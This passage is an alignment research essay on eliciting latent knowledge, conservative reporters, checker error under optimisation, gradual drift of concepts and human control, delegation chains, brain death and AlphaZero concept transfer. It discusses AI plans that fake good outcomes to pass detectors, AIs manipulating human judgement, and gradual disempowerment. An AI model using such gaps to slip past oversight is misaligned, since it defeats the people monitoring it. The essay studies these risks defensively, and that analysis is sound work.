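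The guarantee is therefore strongest where people could have trusted the sensors anyway. Even there, it shows only that some function of the AI's variable gives the human answer. Somebody still has to find that function, and if they use labelled examples to do so, a simulator will fit those examples too.

The conditions could still be useful as a warning. A person's pulse, speech and brain activity normally all show whether she is alive. A simulation of her brain could speak without a pulse, so the usual signs would conflict. A program could detect that conflict in forecast measurements without translating the AI's concepts, but it would miss a plan that faked all the signs together.

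### A cautious reporter that keeps gaining ground

Perhaps people could build a trusted translator gradually, starting with a reporter that outputs "yes" only when it is safe to do so. Alex Flint, Rob Miles and Adam Shimi argued in 2022 that a general method for producing such reporters, which they call automated ontology identification, would have implausible consequences.

Let *C* be a set of cases in which a question such as "is the diamond in the vault?" has a right answer. Let *E* be the easy cases, which people can recognise and label perfectly. A reporter is conservative if it never outputs "yes" when the right answer is "no", though it may output "no" when the right answer is "yes". It is helpful if it outputs "yes" in at least one case outside *E*. The method has to produce a reporter that is both conservative and helpful, using labels from *E* and a predictor whose internal computations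 contain what is needed to answer the question.

If such a reporter says yes in a new case, that answer must be right. People can add the case to the easy set, train another predictor and apply the method again. This gives a growing series of sets,

*E*₀ ⊂ *E*₁ ⊂ *E*₂ ⊂ …,

and as long as a suitable predictor exists at each stage, the method gets stuck only when the easy set includes all of *C*. A limited collection of labelled vault videos would then settle whether the diamond is in the vault after changes that nobody has imagined.

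Flint and colleagues think this is too much to get from the data, because people use their values when they extend a concept. They describe a paragliding event where the organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could have extended their categories in several sensible ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. If the original labels contain nothing about those purposes, it is unclear how a program could learn the right extension from them. The group admits this is a puzzle, not a proof of impossibility.

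One of several objections from readers was that a method can keep improving forever without covering every case. Suppose a classifier handles essays of up to 100,000 characters, and each new version can ignore one more blank space at the end. Every version handles some new essays, but none ever handles a longer essay with no blank spaces at the end. The group agreed that it might need a stronger assumption, for example that each round solves a fixed share of the remaining cases. If that share were 10 percent, only about 0.5 percent of the original cases would remain after 50 rounds.

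Another objection was that a reporter can't be perfectly certain, so each round may add some wrong labels. If each of 100 rounds had an independent 1 percent chance of adding one, the chance of adding none would be about 37 percent. The group suggested training several reporters on different kinds of sensor and accepting a yes only if they all agreed. But the reporters may make the same mistakes, and requiring agreement wouldn't catch those.

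Several readers also noted that repeating the process can't create information. If the original labels don't determine an answer, labels that a program derives from them won't either. The group accepted this and said it had meant the repetition to show how much the method assumes. The original labels may still contain more information than people expect, and the rounds may just be a slow way of extracting it.

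The most important objection for determinacy is that *C* changes meaning during the argument. At first it contains only cases where the question has a clear answer, but the puzzle later comes from cases where people would have to revise their concepts, which shouldn't have been in *C*. One reader suggested that the reporter could answer "ambiguous" in those cases. An AI looking for plans with a clear yes would then avoid the ambiguous ones, and nobody would need to label every possible arrangement of molecules. This is a small version of the determinacy rule, and it requires a reporter that can recognize when a question has no clear answer.

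### Knowing when a case is too far away

Flint and colleagues replied that knowing when to stop also requires knowledge of human values. Suppose an AI operates on a pet dog and turns its whole body into its mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog's molecules now have the opposite handedness from those in all the food on Earth, so it starves. A program asked whether the dog is healthy should not extend the word "healthy" to this case. If the AI does the same to a diamond in a vault, nobody minds, and the diamond is plainly still there.

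This is a problem for any rule that rejects plans far from the labelled examples, because such a rule needs a measure of distance. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues, which query a mentor about unfamiliar inputs, also need a suitable measure to be supplied in advance. Physical distance is not suitable. Moving a sleeping woman to another city moves every atom in her body a long way and clearly leaves her the same person, while changing some of the connections in her brain moves very little matter but may leave it unclear who she is.

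One reader thought a program could learn from the examples themselves when not to answer. If every pilot in the data is either both licensed and experienced or neither, the program can detect when a new pilot has only one of those features and withhold an answer. That seems right when the program already represents the features that matter. But it still needs some basis for using licences and experience rather than the fact that the unlicensed pilots happened to be called John, Sarah and Kelly.

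A refusal rule doesn't have to find the exact edge of a concept, though. It can refuse plans involving mirror images of either dogs or diamonds, and lose only a few harmless plans for diamonds. Another reader in the same discussion made a similar point about the vault, where there seem to be many cases that people can't label even though it is perfectly clear what "the diamond is there" means. A cautious program might cover many of these without coming near the edge. It is hard to show that a particular measure of distance is cautious in every direction that matters, including those nobody has thought of.

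### What a search does to a small error rate

Any of these checks will sometimes make mistakes, and even rare mistakes can matter a great deal when an AI searches for the best plan. Suppose the AI considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 would take the world out of the determinate range. A checker passes all 9,900 good plans and wrongly passes one of the bad ones. It is right about 9,999 of the 10,000 plans, but the AI will still choose the bad plan if it ranks that plan highest among those that passed.

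The AI picks whichever of the 9,901 approved plans looks best. If that is the bad plan, the AI will pick it every time, and the checker's 99.99 percent accuracy doesn't prevent this. If the AI picked at random instead, it would choose the bad plan about once in 9,901 tries.

The bad plan won't always look best. If how good a plan looks were unrelated to whether it is outside the range, the bad plan would look best in only about one in 9,901 searches. But the two are probably related, because a plan that fakes a good outcome, as in the SmartVault, can look better than one that has to produce it.

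Larger searches need better checkers. If the AI considered a million plans with the same proportions, 10,000 would be bad and about 100 of those would pass. To keep the expected number of approved bad plans at one, the checker could pass only 1 in 10,000 bad plans. A detector's high average score on a test set, such as an AUROC of 0.98, is weak evidence that it would meet this standard, because researchers choose the test cases without looking for the ones it gets wrong.

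Searching less hard would help. If the AI chose at random among the 99 best-looking approved plans, it would have at most a 1 in 99 chance of picking the bad one, though it would usually end up with a slightly less attractive plan. ARC similarly suggests, for anomaly detection, having the AI propose plans that work for roughly the same mix of reasons as in the training data.

A second checker would also help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. If it also passed 1 bad plan in 100, the expected number of approved bad plans among the original 10,000 would fall from 1 to 0.01. But Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on a model's activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some pairs. Detectors that instead measured the effect of changing parts of the model were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply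 combining the two kinds didn't improve the results. Keenan and colleagues hope their method will work better as a second check because it doesn't read activations, but they haven't yet measured how often it makes the same mistakes as detectors that do.

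## Gradual drift out of the determinate range

Even an accurate check of each plan can miss a change made in many small steps. Suppose an AI replaces 0.1 percent of a woman's original neurons each day with electronic devices that do the same job. A rule that forbids the AI to change more than 1 percent of her brain must also specify what to compare her brain with.

If it compares her brain with yesterday's, each day's change is a tenth of the limit, so every step passes, and after 1,000 days none of her original neurons is left. If it compares her brain with the one she had before the first operation, the change after *t* days is 0.1*t* percent. That reaches the 1 percent limit on day 10, so the rule stops the AI on day 11.

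### Fixed and moving reference points

A reference point that moves every day only limits how fast the AI can go. With a limit of *c* per step, the total change after *n* steps can reach *n*·*c*, so an AI that made the largest allowed change every day could replace her brain in 100 days. Comparing her brain with last year's would slow the AI down, but it could still replace 1 percent every year and finish in about a century.

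A fixed reference point stops the slow replacement but can also block ordinary growth. The rule about neurons counts only replaced cells, so it doesn't restrict learning. But people will also want to protect things like memory and character, which change even without AI. Suppose a rule limits how far a girl's beliefs and interests may move from what they were when she was six. By sixteen she would be far outside the limit just from growing up, and an AI tutor that followed the rule would have had to stop teaching her long before.

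The neuron rule's starting date also matters. If people adopt the rule when half of the woman's neurons are already electronic, that half counts as part of her normal brain.

Designers could instead add up only the changes that the AI causes. The stepwise baseline of Krakovna and colleagues separates an agent's effects from what would have happened anyway. If each day's 0.1 percent counts towards a lifetime limit of 1 percent, the AI still has to stop on day 11, and the girl can grow up without using any of her limit. The tutor remains a problem, because the AI causes the changes that its teaching produces. People could approve another 1 percent whenever they reached the limit, but by the fiftieth approval, the AI would have replaced half the brain of the woman giving the approvals.

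Whether a question about identity has a clear answer can depend on which earlier time it refers to. "Is she the same person as yesterday?" seems to have a clear answer on each of the 1,000 days, but at the end "Is she the same person as before the first operation?" doesn't. Yet if she is the same person each day as the day before, it seems to follow that she is the same person throughout. This is a version of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, although removing all of them does.

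A list meant to catch slow replacement therefore needs the question with the fixed date. Even then, nobody can name the day when that question's answer stops being clear. Stopping well before any day that people might argue about would be safer than looking for the exact one.

### Judging borderline cases in order

An AI might try to find the edge by asking people every day whether the patient is still clearly the same person. Their answers could depend on the order in which they see the cases. If people tend to keep using a word once they have started, they might say yes on day 600 when they would have said no if they had seen only that day. Psychologists call this hysteresis. People might instead switch early, because each new case differs from the clear ones they remember.

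Égré, in *Soritical Series and Fisher Series*, points out that philosophers have mostly studied vague words through the sorites paradox and have discussed little experimental evidence. Existing experiments have found effects in both directions. In *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* (2013), participants classified coloured squares on the borders between green and blue and between yellow and orange. The researchers were looking for hysteresis, but in both tasks people gave up the first colour word early instead. *Tolerance effect in categorisation with vague predicates* (2013) tested whether disregarding tiny differences affects how people classify a series, such as tomatoes running from red to orange, and also reported a negative effect.

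The effect also occurs with objects of different widths. *Violation of Leggett–Garg Inequality in Perceiving Cup-like Objects and Cognitive Contextuality* reports an experiment in which the order of presentation strongly affected whether people called the same object a cup. The paper describes this as a kind of hysteresis.

These experiments involve simple objects, so they are weak evidence of how a family would judge a patient over three years. They suggest that daily questioning is a poor way to locate the edge of the determinate range, and that an AI could influence the answer by choosing where the series begins. People could partly guard against this by judging the cases out of order, or by having a second group start from the fully replaced brain and work backwards.

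*Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* draws a stronger conclusion. If colours are whatever ordinary colour words name, and people's use of those words changes with the order in which they see the colours, then colours can't be objective properties of things. A similar argument about the word "same" would support Steiner's objection that sameness depends on the observer.

### When the concepts move too

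In the neuron example, the world changes while the meaning of "same person" stays fixed. But people's concepts can also change along with the world. A question may then have a clear answer every year, even though it no longer means in the last year what it meant in the first.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can happen within a single experiment. Participants saw dots for half a second each, in colours ranging from very purple to very blue, and pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue. For one group, 50 percent of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout the 1,000 trials. For the other group, the share was 50 percent for the first 200 trials and then fell in steps to 40, 28, 16 and finally 6 percent.

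As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The first group's answers hardly changed. Six further studies varied the design:

| Study | What was different | Participants analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue dots became rarer | 21 | People called more dots blue |
| 2 | The researchers warned people of the decrease | 39 | Same effect |
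| 3 | Some people had instructions, or instructions and a cash prize, to stay consistent | 91 | Same effect |
| 4 | For some people, the decrease was sudden | 37 | Same effect |
| 5 | Blue dots became more common | 22 | People called fewer dots blue |
| 6 | Threatening faces became rarer | 48 | People called more faces threatening |
| 7 | Unethical research proposals became rarer | 84 | People rejected more ambiguous proposals |

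One of the ambiguous proposals was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would really cause itching. The third study offered a $10 prize to each of the five most consistent participants. Judging by the study's estimates, the prize reduced the effect by about 30 percent, while the instruction alone was associated with an effect about 27 percent larger.

The samples were small and consisted entirely of Harvard students. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page on a site that collects replication proposals, nominates the study and asks for collaborators. Other researchers have tested when the effect occurs.

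In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why the original study seems to contradict older research, which found that people searching luggage scans for weapons miss more of them when they are rare. Lyu and colleagues cut the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 percent and analysed the answers of 51 people. Without feedback, people called more dots blue, as in the original study. When the program told them after each dot whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how rarely they are answering "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms and become stricter.

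A second experiment, using rounded and bumpy shapes, gave a similar result, except that the original effect disappeared when people had first done the task with feedback. In a large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next* again found that people became stricter with feedback. Without feedback, the effect was weak and not statistically significant.

Feedback can't keep people consistent about cases that have no right answer, and it is hard to provide even when a right answer exists. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people who check identity cards, points out that if anyone knew the truth about each card, nobody would need a human to check it.

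The effect may also depend on the subject. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, by Albrecht and Spektor, cites experiments that found it in judgements of women's body size but not of men's. One explanation is that people judge an item partly by its rank among recent items, but rank alone wouldn't explain this difference. Albrecht and Spektor also trained a very small neural network on a series in which one category became rare. On a test with the same imbalance, it recognised every item in the common category but only 61 percent of those in the rare one, so its mistakes favoured the common category. A machine's categories could therefore drift in the opposite direction from people's, though this result is little evidence about large models.

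The fifth study describes the more worrying direction for an AI that has to keep questions determinate. If tampering with people's brains became common, people might reserve the word "tampering" for the worst cases. "Has anybody tampered with her brain?" would then have a clear and reassuring answer that it wouldn't have had before. The opposite shift, in which people see threats in harmless cases because real threats have become rare, would mostly waste time and rule out useful plans.

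People could watch for both shifts by keeping a set of old cases and judging them again every few years. Levari and colleagues detected the change in a similar way, by comparing early and late answers for the same colours. But a new answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Levari and colleagues cite a 1960 dictionary that defined aggression as an unprovoked attack or invasion, a much narrower meaning than it has now, and they take no position on whether such broadening is good or bad.

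### People who slowly lose their judgement

Keeping old cases helps only if people can still judge them competently. Christiano and colleagues describe how a change in the air could erode this ability. Humans are adapted to breathing certain gases at a certain pressure, and a slight change might have no immediate effect but gradually damage their reasoning. An outside observer might not notice, because by the time the damage mattered, its results would be subtle and far removed from anything familiar.

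Comparing alternative histories is the proposed defence against subtle manipulation by an adversary, but it gives the wrong answer here. Suppose the AI considers 1,000 mixtures of air, and people can still think clearly in only 10 of them. In those 10, people rate an absurd plan 0. In the other 990, they come to believe the plan is wonderful and rate it 1. The average rating is 0.99, so the AI concludes that the plan is good and that the few who object are outliers.

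In the paperclip advertisement example, the rare history was the one in which somebody had manipulated the viewer, whereas here the rare histories are the ones with the conditions human reasoning needs. Averaging treats both cases the same way, because in each an unusual situation leads to an unusual opinion.

Christiano and colleagues would keep the average as a starting point but let it give way to evidence about which situation is most like the one people are adapted to. A simple way to do this would be to give each history *i* a weight *w*ᵢ for its similarity to those conditions and use

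Σ *w*ᵢ*V*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *V*ᵢ is the rating from that history. If the 10 mixtures close to ordinary air each have a weight of 1, and the others each have a weight of 0.001, the rating of the absurd plan falls from 0.99 to about 0.09.

The remedy is therefore to keep individuals and groups, where possible, in conditions they are adapted to. The AI only has to notice that the air is unfamiliar and prefer the closest available match to ordinary air, even if it doesn't understand how a new gas affects the brain. Christiano and colleagues warn against simply trusting whatever would have happened without the AI, because other sophisticated systems might be manipulating people in that scenario.

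This uses a fixed reference point for people's surroundings but not for the people themselves. The girl can change all her beliefs between six and sixteen, as long as she grows up breathing normal air and talking to other people. That avoids much of the trouble with a fixed rule about her beliefs. But people still have to decide which old conditions to keep. Humans lived with malaria for most of their history, and nobody wants to bring it back because it is familiar. It is also harder to say what social life people are adapted to than what air they need, since someone born in 1950 and someone born in 2010 grew up talking to their friends in different ways.

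Christiano and colleagues see this more as a general problem of fast technological change than as an alignment problem. If change is slow, they expect fairly simple reasoning to be enough at first, because nobody is searching for the mixture of air that does the most harm. An AI could shield people from some changes or agree with other AIs to slow them down. A slower pace helps only if somebody keeps comparing people with how they were at the start, since the damage from the air is also slow.

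### Drift that nobody intends

Social change could have a similar effect even if every AI did what its owner wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human work. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. If it gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits, that reason weakens. Companies replace workers because their competitors do, and each replacement can make sense on its own while people's overall influence declines.

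In one version of this future, the economy grows and people remain rich. They are clearly alive and healthy, but it may be much less clear whether they still govern themselves. They might vote in every election while AI systems advise them, write the laws and run the departments that carry out those laws.

Yearly comparisons could miss this drift, just as daily ones miss the replacement of neurons. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60 percent for more than a century. If it fell by half a percentage point a year, no single year's drop would look alarming, but the share would reach zero in 120 years. Comparing each year's share with today's would reveal the trend much earlier, but not whether people had lost influence or had bought the machines and stopped working.

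Cultural change is harder to measure against a fixed standard, because culture shapes what people want. Harmful ideas have always spread, but those that badly damaged the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. Kulveit and colleagues think this limit could weaken once AI systems can create and spread ideas without relying on people. Asking people whether they are content would then be a weak test, because their standards of contentment might have drifted too.

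The early stages may not involve independent AIs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects workers to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could move away from those values while people still do part of it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control in military systems might go unnoticed until people have given up their authority. It suggests tracking control over long periods, although researchers still need to define formally what to track.

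Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that societies would drift so passively. In his view, these scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it, such as political conflict and organised resistance. People respond to what they think is coming as well as to what has happened, so fear of losing control could cause an abrupt change long before AI systems had much power. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of smooth decline. But people must recognise a loss to resist it, and if Levari and colleagues' fifth study is any guide, they may recognise losses less readily as losses become common.

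A different objection, from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good outcome and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. The essay also asks whether people could deal with problems as they emerge. A rule that kept questions about human control clearly answerable would allow for both possibilities, because people could still choose to hand over a decision. They would have to do so openly, while they could still tell how much control they were giving up.

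## Extending human concepts in stages

The range of states in which human questions have clear answers depends on how people use words, so it can grow without any change in the world. Nobody can yet say whether a man survives a destructive brain scan. If people settled what "survive" means in such cases, "is he alive?" would have a clear answer after a scan, and an AI would no longer have to treat scanning as an exotic transformation. The restriction on the AI would loosen each time people extended a concept like this.

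Let Detₜ(*L*) be the determinate range for a list *L* when people use words as they do in year *t*. A careful extension would satisfy

Detₜ(*L*) ⊂ Detₜ₊₁(*L*), with the same answers as before throughout Detₜ(*L*).

Each stage extends a concept to new states while old cases keep their old answers. Drift in a word's meaning can change those old answers. If people come to reserve "tampering" for the worst cases, some old cases get new answers even though nobody decided that they should.

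### The delegation chain

Christiano and colleagues don't ask anybody today to design the concepts of the future. They describe a delegation chain, in which each person judges only what is close at hand and then chooses whom to trust with the next judgement:

1. The AI considers many plans and predicts the world that each would lead to.
2. Today's person looks at the next 24 hours in each of those worlds, asks plain questions about them, and picks the person she would most like to judge next. This is usually herself tomorrow. She might pick somebody else if she is about to die, or if she thinks somebody else is wiser.
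3. That person picks a successor from the same set of predicted worlds. She doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict her choice.
4. The chain continues for a long time, and the AI chooses today's action by predicting how much the last person would like it.

Suppose one plan locks the front door tonight and another leaves it open. The reporter predicts that the woman will have eaten by tomorrow under the first plan and missed a meal under the second. She picks the version of herself who has eaten. She makes this choice with concepts she already has, without trying to work out which plan leads to a better century. A person hundreds of links later may have learned enough to judge things that she can't, such as whether a scanned mind is the same person.

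The real world is uncertain, so each person would choose among gambles. One plan might give a 90 percent chance of a healthy successor and a 10 percent chance of a sick one. Christiano and colleagues admit that combining the judgements of all these possible people isn't straightforward, but they think it can be done.

They also don't expect an AI to predict in any detail what somebody far along the chain will think. It only has to work out that such people will want safety and resources, and will be unhappy if they have lost all influence. An AI that can plan to gain power for its own future copies should be able to reason this far on behalf of people.

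Christiano and colleagues assume that an AI can keep people safe, that people will let it mostly wait, that the AI can do basic reasoning about what people want, and that the people themselves are basically reasonable. The last assumption is the most demanding for a chain that extends concepts, because each person's good sense depends on the choices of everyone before her.

### Errors that add up and errors that people correct

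Small errors at each link could take the whole process off course, but Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries much the same risk. People using the chain could be as cautious about changing themselves as they are now.

How good this reply is depends on whether later people correct earlier mistakes. Suppose each link adds an error of size *e*, always in the same direction, and people notice and undo a share *k* of the error they have inherited. The total error then follows

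*E*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *k*)·*E*ₙ + *e*.

If each daily link adds an error *e* of 1 and nobody corrects anything, the total error reaches 10,000 after 10,000 links, or about 27 years. If people correct 1 percent of the accumulated error each day (*k* = 0.01), the total levels off at *e*/*k*, which is 100.

Ordinary life contains many such corrections. Friends object, children reject their parents' opinions, and bad decisions have painful results. The comparison with ordinary life is therefore fairly reassuring about meals and friendships, but less so about concepts. Somebody who skips dinner is hungry by midnight. If a person at link 40 wrongly decides that having one's mind copied counts as survival, however, there may be no sign of the mistake the next day.

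The chain lets later people object. A later person may find that the AI can't get her any food tonight, and wish that it had acted differently last year. The AI is only predicting her, so it can take her complaint into account before it makes last year's decision. But Christiano has pointed out a flaw. If someone notices that her world went wrong early on, reporting it may lead the AI to choose a different past, in which she never exists, so she might prefer to say that everything is fine.

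### Brain death

Doctors, courts and legislators have already extended one basic concept, death. Before mechanical ventilators, if a person's heartbeat or brain function stopped, the other soon stopped too, along with breathing. Ventilators changed this, so the old signs of death could conflict. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) describes patients who had no awareness, no brain stem reflexes and no breathing of their own, but whose hearts kept beating with a machine's help.

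In 1968 a Harvard committee chaired by Henry Beecher proposed counting such patients as dead. Its criteria included no brain stem reflexes, no spontaneous breathing and a flat electroencephalogram (a recording of the brain's electrical activity). The committee's main reasons were practical, since treatment burdened patients and families and was costly for hospitals. The change also helped transplant surgeons, who could take organs that still had a blood supply.

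The law took longer. In May 1968 surgeons in Virginia removed Bruce Tucker's heart and kidneys without his family's consent. The family sued for wrongful death, and the surgeons won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker was already dead because of the condition of his brain. Kansas had passed the first statute recognising brain death in 1970. Other states followed with different wording, so the same patient could be legally dead in one state and alive in another.

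The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law that states could adopt, appeared in 1980. It took 12 years to get from the Harvard criteria to this agreed text. Under the act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing, or after "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". By Clinton's count, 37 states now have it.

The drafters succeeded partly by not trying to settle whether brain death really is death. In the 1970s the philosopher Richard Roelofs had distinguished between asking whether brain death is a kind of death, as a square is a kind of rectangle, and asking whether people should treat it as death. A presidential commission that backed the act in 1981 concentrated on the second, practical question, because a philosophical argument could have reduced support for the act. The neurologist James Bernat and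 two colleagues objected that a standard of death has to work in every case, not just most. They proposed a law based on the idea that all human death is brain death, and that heartbeat and breathing are only evidence about the brain.

The agreement held fairly well for decades, but it had a gap. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, notes that about half of patients diagnosed as brain dead still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control how much water the kidneys retain. Those patients pass the accepted tests for brain death without having lost "all functions of the entire brain". The act left the choice of tests to the medical profession, and American neurologists published guidelines in 1995 and revised them in 2010 and 2023, according to *Role of Clinical and Multimodality Neuroimaging in the Evaluation of Brain Death*.

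The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, began to revise the act in 2020. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes one proposal to let doctors declare death even if the hypothalamus still worked, and another to give up the idea that failing the neurological tests amounts to biological death. One option in a 2023 draft would have required permanent coma, loss of spontaneous breathing and loss of brain stem reflexes, instead of the loss of all brain functions. NCBC and USCCB (2023), a Catholic bioethics centre and the American bishops' conference, objected that this would accept partial brain death.

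The commission paused the work that year. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024) explain in *By Statute or by Common Law?* that a broadly acceptable definition needed more time and public deliberation. All three held leading roles on the drafting committee, which had more than 100 outside observers. In May 2026 the Uniform Law Commission's *Drafting Committees* page still listed the project as inactive.

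Whether a patient counts as dead can still depend on where the patient is. *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* explains that people in New Jersey who reject brain death on religious grounds can require doctors to determine death by the heart and lungs instead. Ma (2026), in *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny*, reports that the parents of a two-year-old girl in Texas sued to stop a hospital from even testing her for brain death. A state legislator who drew attention to the case said, "This is not settled science." In November, Stein (2026), in *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'*, reported another dispute, over retrieving organs while keeping blood flowing through them. The dead donor rule forbids surgeons to take vital organs from a donor who isn't yet dead.

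After 58 years, the settlement is nearly complete if measured by how few deaths are disputed in court. Thumma and colleagues put brain death at less than half of 1 percent of all American deaths, and only a few of those cases reach a court. But the settlement is badly incomplete for the patients for whom the concept was extended, because people still disagree about whether they are dead. The law did better at creating a new question with a clear answer, "does this state count him as dead?", than at settling the original one. An AI could keep the answer to the legal question clear while many families and doctors still found the original question unclear.

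One case isn't enough to tell how long other extensions would take. Better scientific advice might have shortened parts of this one, such as the argument over what the tests detect, but it seems less likely to have settled what families, churches and legislators were willing to accept.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Ventilators forced people to extend one of their own concepts. An AI might instead already have a useful concept that people could try to learn. Researchers have tested this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts inside the program, although it had never seen a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked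 for concepts that people didn't have.

They represented a concept as a direction *v* in the network's internal activations. For a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line that it had considered, and looked for the sparsest *v* that fitted the preferred line better at every step:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v*·*z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*.

Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations at step *t* of the preferred and worse lines, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *v*. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that AlphaZero avoids.

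Schut and colleagues next required that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero be able to learn the concept from examples, and the procedure for choosing that version removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 percent of the remainder because human games explained those concepts too well. These two stages would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked through chess puzzles in three phases. They first solved puzzles without help. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations but no verbal explanation. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

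| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from 25 to 47 percent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, most players would have used a rook to press the attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. A grandmaster described another of its ideas as useful but "not natural".

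This is good evidence that strong players can learn something new from AlphaZero, but weaker evidence that they acquired its concepts. There was no comparison group, and the new puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have just learned to look for stranger moves, though they think such experienced players would be less prone to this. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also describes grandmasters who named AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one.

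Chess also differs from questions about identity in that a player who doubts AlphaZero's move can play on and see who wins. If an AI taught people a new concept of survival, they could learn to apply it exactly as the AI does, but no comparable result would show them whether they should.

Naming machine concepts is harder still. Schut and colleagues found the ones they studied difficult to label without oversimplifying, and suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* proposes inventing such words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that they want to teach machines. The paper's first demonstration used newly trained words to let people control how long or how varied a language model's answers were. Teaching the model these concepts was the easier direction, because people already understood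 length and variety.

The concepts that matter most may also be the furthest from human ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in the deeper layers that account for its stronger play. The deeper layers might still hold those concepts in a form that the researchers' methods missed.

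### When training outpaces science

Christiano and colleagues consider a much more ambitious version of the same idea, in which AI assistants help people do science until they understand everything the SmartVault's AI understands. They assume the assistants are honest and work as well as possible, and still find a counterexample.

The predictor gets its knowledge from gradient descent, a training method that adjusts a network's numbers in small steps to improve its predictions. Scientists get theirs by proposing and testing ideas they can understand. Nothing guarantees that both methods reach the same knowledge with the same effort. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second system might take far more computing power to train.

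Suppose a given amount of computing power trains a predictor that uses 1,000 regularities, while the same amount used for assisted science explains only 50 of them. A reporter could reason perfectly from those 50 and answer correctly in every case people could check, but it would fail when a plan relied on one of the other 950. ARC wants a method that takes little more computing power than training the AI without safeguards, so it can't wait for science to explain the rest.

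The chess results don't settle this, because Schut and colleagues deliberately kept the concepts that were easy to teach and discarded most of the others. The results do show that learning an idea from examples can be much quicker than discovering it. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student network reached a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

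Christiano and colleagues make a similar point with a thought experiment. If aliens simulating our universe gave people the program, people might match it to everyday objects within a few years, even if discovering its rules themselves would have taken tens of thousands of years. But they would still need a way to recognise the correct match, which is again the problem of the trusted translator.

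Slow human science is less damaging for the delegation chain, because people can decide what "survive" should mean for a scanned mind without understanding everything the AI knows. They need a true description of what the scan does, in terms they already have. The determinate range would probably grow far more slowly than the AI's abilities, and the restriction would last longer, which matters if other people's AI systems aren't held back in the same way.

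### Rob Miles's argument about values

It would be quicker if an AI could learn human concepts from examples and extend them itself, but the way people extend a concept depends on what they value, as with the paragliding pilots. One attraction of ARC's approach is that the AI would learn only human concepts, and people would apply their own values to its answers. The training questions would be like "is the diamond on the pedestal?" and never "should we carry out this plan?" Rob Miles, drawing on conversations with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Adam Shimi, objected that examples chosen to leave values out can't determine how people will revise their concepts when they meet something very strange.

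Brain death illustrates the argument well. Three rules were available for deciding whether a patient was dead:

| Rule for calling a patient dead | Ordinary death in 1900 | No brain function, heart beating on a ventilator | Breathes unaided, but will never be conscious again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat and breathing have stopped for good | Dead | Alive | Alive |
| The whole brain has stopped for good | Dead | Dead | Alive |
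| Consciousness has gone for good | Dead | Dead | Dead |

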